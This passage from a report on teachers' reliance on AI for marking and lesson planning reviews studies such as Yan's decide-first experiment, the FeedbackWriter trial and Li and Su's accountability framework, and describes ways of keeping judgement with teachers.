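Two registered trials could supply that comparison. In *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2025) planned to have 1,500 schoolteachers mark several short pieces of work. For each piece, the teacher would see no AI mark, an AI mark, or an AI mark with a one-sentence reason and some context. Some of the AI's marks would be wrong, so the trial could show whether teachers accept correct marks and reject incorrect ones, and whether an explanation helps them tell the difference. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that an explanation might simply make teachers agree with the AI more. The trial was due to end on 31 January 2026.

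The second, AEA RCT Registry's *Teacher Biases and AI* (2026), is closer to how a teacher might use a chatbot for marking. The researchers planned to have 3,000 teachers mark real handwritten work, a third without AI, a third with an ordinary chatbot and a third with a chatbot trained by the researchers to be either fair or harsh. They would also vary the students' names at random to test whether teachers mark the same work differently for different students and whether AI makes this better or worse. The study was due to end on 10 July 2026.

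Neither trial appears to have published results by early December 2026. Both registry entries still list the trial as in development, but the researchers last updated them in October 2025 and January 2026, so the entries don't show whether either trial took place. Monash University's 2026 announcement of the Greek results still listed AI's effect on teachers' marking biases among the projects the team was exploring.

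## What keeps the judgement with the teacher

The Greek teachers who saw a harsh mark made the final decision on the grade, but they corrected only part of the error. A school that wants its teachers to use their own judgement can change when they see the AI's answer, how the software presents it, what they know about AI, or what they have to account for. Researchers have tested some of these changes, mostly on trainee teachers and university teaching assistants.

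### Deciding before seeing the advice

A teacher can decide for herself before looking at the AI's suggestions. Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, tested this on 240 trainee teachers at one Chinese university. They read short classroom scenarios and chose one of four teaching plans and one of four reasons for it. An answer counted as right only if both choices matched those of a seven-expert panel.

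In one scenario, a student rarely volunteers an answer but takes notes and finishes the work. The experts thought silence alone was too little evidence of disengagement. The misleading advice was to call on students at random, on the assumption that the silence was a sign of low engagement.

Yan randomly assigned 80 trainees to each of three groups:

- One group chose a plan and a reason, then read the AI's advice, then gave a final answer.
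- Another group saw the advice together with the scenario and answered. A prompt then asked them to reread the scenario and keep or change their answer.
- The third group worked without AI.

Both AI groups answered 12 scenarios, and the advice was misleading in six of them. GPT-4 had drafted the advice and Yan had revised it, so that trainees with the same version of the test read identical text. The main results cover the 218 trainees who passed an attention check and did not rush.

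| Result | Decided first | Saw advice first |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading advice: right answer | 53.5% | 37.3% |
| Misleading advice: copied both the plan and the reason | 25.8% | 46.8% |
| Misleading advice: some other wrong answer | 20.7% | 16.0% |
| Good advice: right answer | 65.2% | 66.2% |

Trainees who saw misleading AI advice before deciding did worse than those without AI, while those who decided first did about as well. Deciding first therefore seems to have prevented most of the harm, but in about one case in ten a trainee started with the right answer and switched to a wrong one after reading misleading advice.

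The trainees who saw the advice first were also prompted to reread the scenario, which gave them a chance to check the advice. This is similar to a school telling teachers to review AI output, yet the trainees still copied the misleading advice in full nearly half the time. Every trainee in that group got the prompt, so the experiment can't show whether they would have done worse without it.

### The price of deciding first

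Yan found no significant loss of accuracy from trainees clinging to an answer they had already chosen when the AI offered a better one. Trainees who decided first were one percentage point less accurate when the advice was good, and in about a fifth of those cases they switched from a wrong answer to the right one.

But the experiment was too small to rule out a larger loss. Its margin of error runs from a loss of roughly 12 points to a gain of about 3. The size of the loss matters because real AI advice is probably wrong less than half the time. If deciding first loses one point when the advice is good and gains 16 when it is bad, it helps on average whenever the AI is wrong more than about one time in 17. If it loses 12 points when the advice is good, the AI has to be wrong more than four times in ten for deciding first to help.

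The scenarios were also simpler than real teaching. The trainees picked from lists, and the experts who set the right answers had also vetted the advice. Yan did not register the analysis plan in advance and was not blinded to the group assignments. The result still held when Yan put the excluded trainees back in and when each scenario was dropped in turn.

The main drawback is the time this takes. A teacher who marks sixty essays before looking at the AI's marks gains a second set of marks but saves no time. Planning may be quicker, because she could write down just the lesson's goal, what her class finds hard and the rough order of activities before asking for a draft. For the fractions lesson, writing "ribbon first, rule last" would take a few seconds and would make a draft with the rule in minute five look wrong. Yan's scenarios required a complete answer, so it is unclear whether a short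 note would work as well.

### Tools that start with the teacher's ideas

Software can have teachers set out what students should think about before the AI writes any questions. *Concept Catalyst* (Mansi, Newton and colleagues, 2026) describes such a tool for engineering teachers. The teacher starts with a paragraph about a design task, such as building a bridge, and highlights the important ideas. She arranges them in a concept map, a diagram of how ideas relate, and selects the ones she wants questions about. The tool inserts these into a ready-made request to ChatGPT. She can then edit, regenerate or delete the questions ChatGPT returns.

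The tool that Mansi and colleagues call "scrutable" lets the teacher inspect and change the information ChatGPT receives, but it doesn't show her how ChatGPT turns her map into questions. If the questions don't cover cost, she can add cost to the map and try again.

They tried the idea with ten middle- and high-school engineering teachers, in sessions of about 55 minutes. The software had not been built yet, so a researcher played its part, filling in a mock-up on an online whiteboard and copying text to and from ChatGPT. One teacher added "construction cost" to the map under "materials" after remembering that students have to decide how much glue and tape to use. Teachers might forget to type this kind of classroom knowledge into a chatbot.

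Several teachers didn't know what to put in the map until they had read the sample paragraph. The tool can write that paragraph, and when it does, the first ideas come from the AI rather than the teacher.

All ten teachers found the questions relevant, though one complained of "fancy talk". This is weak evidence that the tool protects their judgement, because the researchers did not compare it with ordinary ChatGPT, every teacher worked on the same bridge task, and no bad question was planted to see who would remove it.

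Aila, the English lesson planner, involves the teacher later. Oak National Academy deliberately avoided producing lessons "at the touch of a button", according to its record *Aila (Oak's AI Lesson Assistant)*, published on the UK government's website in December 2024. Teachers go through the plan and agree each section in turn, including the outcome, the likely misconceptions and the quizzes. They can ask Aila to make a section harder or add detail, and they can edit everything at the end.

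This gives a teacher many chances to object, but she can start by typing only a subject or a lesson title, so the AI may propose each section before she has thought about it. That order worked badly in Yan's experiment. The record describes how Aila should work but gives no figures for how often teachers change a section before agreeing to it.

### Comments that assistants adopt, edit or discard

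The teaching assistants in the Michigan trial saw the AI's assessment from the start. FeedbackWriter, the tool that Lu and colleagues built for economics essays, assesses each rubric item, highlights the relevant sentences and drafts a comment, which it shows alongside one that instructors have used in earlier terms. The feedback box stays empty until the teaching assistant clicks on a suggestion or types something, so no feedback is sent by default. Lu and colleagues designed it this way to discourage over-reliance.

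The trial ran from January to April 2025 with 354 students and 11 assistants. Students wrote two essays and revised each one after getting comments. Lu and colleagues randomly chose which assistants would use FeedbackWriter for the first essay, while the others used a similar screen without AI suggestions. The two groups swapped for the second essay.

Students' revised essays scored about five percentage points higher when the students received comments through FeedbackWriter. Lu and colleagues compare this to moving a student from the middle of the class to the 70th percentile. But an AI scored the essays, using the same model and rubric method as the tool. If the tool wrongly marks something as missing from an essay, its comment may lead the student to add it, and the scorer will then reward the addition. This is less of a worry because the expert who judged 60 of the essays agreed with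 the scorer on most items.

Students also took a test after revising, marked by people who didn't know which kind of feedback each student had received. The two groups' scores did not differ significantly, and the tool did not save the assistants any time. The University of Michigan's news article about the trial, *AI helps instructors give better feedback but can’t replace them*, mentions neither result and describes AI as a way to "improve learning outcomes".

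The assistants inserted 3,141 of the AI's comments and 1,348 of the older ones, and edited about 18% of these. The rest went to students unchanged, a share similar to that in the Tutoria logs. But these assistants could choose between two comments or write their own, so an unchanged comment is better evidence here that they made a choice.

The teachers' edits show what the AI was missing. They shortened comments that students would skip, and added hints when a student had nearly met an item but might not see what was wrong. When a student had misunderstood a whole concept, some teachers replaced several of the AI's comments with one broader comment.

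The teachers concentrated on what affected the grade. They corrected 2,747 of the AI's judgements about rubric items, which they used to give scores, but moved its highlights only 11 times. They said they always made their own judgement before checking the AI's, but the screen displayed the AI's judgement in colour beside the essay, and the logs don't show which they considered first.

Corrections on first drafts fell from 4.7 per essay in the first assignment to 0.7 in the second, which Lu and colleagues credit to clearer rubrics. For example, a rubric item about why a public good has "free-riders" now also defined them as people who benefit from the good without paying for it. Different assistants used the tool for the second assignment, so the drop can't be due to assistants getting used to it, but it could be because the second group trusted the tool more.

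Keeping the judgement with the teacher takes work, including writing clear rubrics. The lead instructor had taught the course more than 50 times and refined the rubrics with the researchers, which few schoolteachers could do for every assignment. Assistants with AI did better on one measure than assistants without it, but no group received the AI's comments directly, so the trial doesn't show that the assistants' corrections improved those comments.

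### Telling revision from copying

Planning involves more decisions than marking, and researchers have tried to sort trainee teachers by how they make those decisions. *Navigating Social Studies Lesson Planning with Generative AI* describes 22 trainee social studies teachers whose use of AI ranged from "instrumental" to "critical". *Should There be a Teacher In-the-Loop?* (2026) cites research by Choi and colleagues in which teachers used AI output directly, revised it, analysed it and asked again, or rejected it.

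In *Negotiating epistemic authority in AI-assisted lesson planning*, Pang, Zuo and Li (2026) argue that how much a teacher edits is a poor guide to how much the teacher decides. They recorded the screens of five trainee mathematics teachers in China while each planned a lesson with a chatbot. Fifteen days later, they replayed moments from the recordings and asked the trainees what they had been thinking. They identified 34 decisions, such as whether to keep an example or a time allocation, and examined whose reasons had settled each one.

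| Whose reasons settled it | Decisions | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The trainee's | 16 | The trainee had a reason that did not depend on the AI, and the plan reflected it |
| Both | 12 | The trainee set limits or made the choice, but the AI supplied the substance or the confirmation |
| The AI's | 6 | The trainee adopted the AI's idea without evaluating it, or noticed a problem and left it in the plan |

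A trainee who kept the AI's exact words could still count as making the decision herself if she had tested them against her own knowledge of mathematics or students, while one who sent many requests and made many edits might not. The same trainee could make one decision herself and defer to the AI on the next, so the researchers dropped their early labels for people, such as "critical architect" and "passive relay".

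Two weaknesses stood out. In four decisions, trainees doubted the AI's output and then asked the same AI to confirm it. In the fractions lesson, this would mean asking ChatGPT whether its explanation of the upside-down rule is correct and moving on if the reply is yes. In three other decisions, all by one trainee, the trainee recognised a teaching problem but planned no response. The trainee would sound thoughtful in an interview about that lesson, but the class would still be taught from a plan with the problem in it.

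The counts are rough. A second researcher, working separately, agreed on who had settled the decision in 76% of cases, and trainees who explain a decision two weeks later may supply reasons they did not have at the time. But the interviews can also reveal reasons that a log of edits alone would not show. In one case, a trainee seemed to delete AI content for no reason in the screen recording, and only the later interview revealed a concern about pacing.

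### Training

Access to AI doesn't seem to teach trainees how to use it well. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Unscaffolded GenAI Use on Pre-Service Teachers’ AI Readiness*, followed 52 trainee chemistry teachers through an 11-week course on lesson design. One class could use generative AI for its coursework but got no guidance on how, and the other could not use it. At the end, both classes wrote a lesson plan under the same conditions as before, and the class with AI averaged 81.5, compared with 86.9 for the class without it.

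The difference could have other causes. Zhang and colleagues compared two existing classes instead of randomly assigning individuals, and the markers, one of whom taught the course, read the plans class by class. Both classes also improved a great deal, from the low 60s. Still, the trainees with AI could use it during the final task and did not produce better plans.

Zhang and colleagues also describe a study that used activity records to reconstruct, step by step, how trainee teachers worked. Those without training in how to think about AI tended towards "linear extraction", taking the AI's output and moving on. Those whose training prompted them to reflect went back to review and revise more often. Training may change habits, but a teacher can revise a plan several times and still miss what is wrong with it.

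The most common remedy is to teach people about AI in general. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) recommends teaching them how the systems work and where they fail, including that the systems' explanations can be unfaithful or inconsistent. This could correct some false beliefs, but a teacher who learns that chatbots make mistakes still has to work out whether a particular answer key contains one. A short warning could also make her reject good advice along with bad. There is little sign that knowing about technology protects people, since the Greek teachers who rated their own skills highly were more affected by the AI label than the others.

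Training in the task itself may help more, though it has limits too. Chen and colleagues found that trained tutors followed wrong AI verdicts less often than lay people did for three of the four kinds of advice. The exception was a verdict with only a written reason, which misled both groups about equally. This may be because people who have learned to expect reasons find a plausible explanation hardest to resist.

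Other proposals would have trainees practise on cases. Yan suggests that they record a plan and a reason, read the AI's recommendation, look for evidence for and against it, and justify any change. *Teaching Teachers in the Age of AI*, a teacher educator's reflection on their own teaching of lesson planning, describes adding AI feedback as one of several checkpoints while trainees gradually take on more of the planning themselves. The author thinks this can help trainees learn to think like teachers, but the essay does not measure the result.

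### Those who gain most and can check least

Newer and less confident teachers gained most in the Aila trial, but beginners are also the least able to check what a planning tool gives them.

Pang and colleagues explain that a complete AI plan may define the teaching problem, the solution and the criteria for judging it before a beginning teacher has formed her own view. She may find nothing wrong with a plan that introduces the fractions rule in minute five because she has never watched a class learn the rule without understanding it.

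Deciding before seeing an AI's advice can protect a beginner's existing judgement, but it can't improve it. In Yan's experiment, trainees who decided first and then saw misleading advice did about as well as those without AI, and both groups were often wrong. Trainees who scored higher on a set of scenarios beforehand did better in the main test. Deciding first seemed to help both undergraduates and master's students, but none were working teachers with years of experience.

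Beginners could use AI less for planning until they know more, but they have the heaviest workload and would lose the most help. They could also use it only for parts of a lesson that they can check against a textbook or rubric, and ask a person to look at the rest. A mentor could read the plan's sequence in a few minutes and ask why the rule comes first. *Should There be a Teacher In-the-Loop?* cites research by Shenoy and Saarela in which teachers' learning about AI includes exchange with peers and human mentoring. Mentoring would shift some of the checking to experienced colleagues, adding to their own workload.

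### Rules, accountability and time to check

Schools can also try to keep decisions with teachers by making them answerable for those decisions. Li and Su suggest that clear rules about what teachers may hand to AI, and who must check it, are likely to lead teachers to expect that they will have to explain their decisions. People who expect this tend to look harder at the evidence and consider alternatives. Such teachers are therefore likely to check AI output more carefully, rely on it only where the evidence is good, record important uses and ask for help with hard cases.

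Li and Su want accountability to mean that teachers can explain how they reached a decision, and they warn that punishing bad outcomes can make people defensive. A teacher who fears blame may hide her use of AI or avoid it altogether.

They treat doubt as useful up to a point. A teacher who is unsure about an AI comment may reread the student's work, but one who is unsure about everything may be unable to decide, or may defer to the AI. Knowing about AI should help her see what to check. Doubt is useful only if teachers feel it when they should, and Yan's trainees felt too little of it. Their confidence averaged about 77 out of 100 when they were right and about 64 when they were wrong.

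Li and Su present the framework as five propositions for others to examine and state that it has "not yet been empirically validated". The Michigan assistants' behaviour is consistent with it, because they corrected the AI's judgements, which fed into scores, but rarely corrected its highlights. However, they used the highlights only to find the relevant sentences, so they may have seen no need to correct them.

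Official guidance already assigns responsibility to teachers. Huang reports that Alabama's guidelines require teachers to verify what AI produces. UNESCO, the United Nations education agency, emphasises human oversight in its guidance on generative AI and lists critical evaluation among the skills teachers need, according to Li and Su. Alabama's rule is easier to apply to a particular worksheet than UNESCO's approach. Oak builds the checking into its Aila software by requiring teachers to approve each section.

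Requiring teachers to check AI output doesn't give them time to do it. If checking an AI's comments properly takes two minutes per paper, sixty papers take two hours. The Michigan assistants did check, and their marking took as long as it did without AI. A school that introduces AI to save time and also requires careful checking may be making conflicting demands. Li and Su make a similar point about leaders who reward speed while formally requiring careful review.

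They recommend short rules that a teacher can remember while working. For any important use of AI, she should know what she may hand over, what she must check, who has the authority to decide and whom to ask when something is beyond her expertise. They would keep records only for uses with serious consequences, since logging every worksheet would add to the workload. Their framework also counts not using AI as a responsible choice when a teacher can't check the result. The mathematics teacher in Punjab expected colleagues facing a month's backlog to use it anyway.
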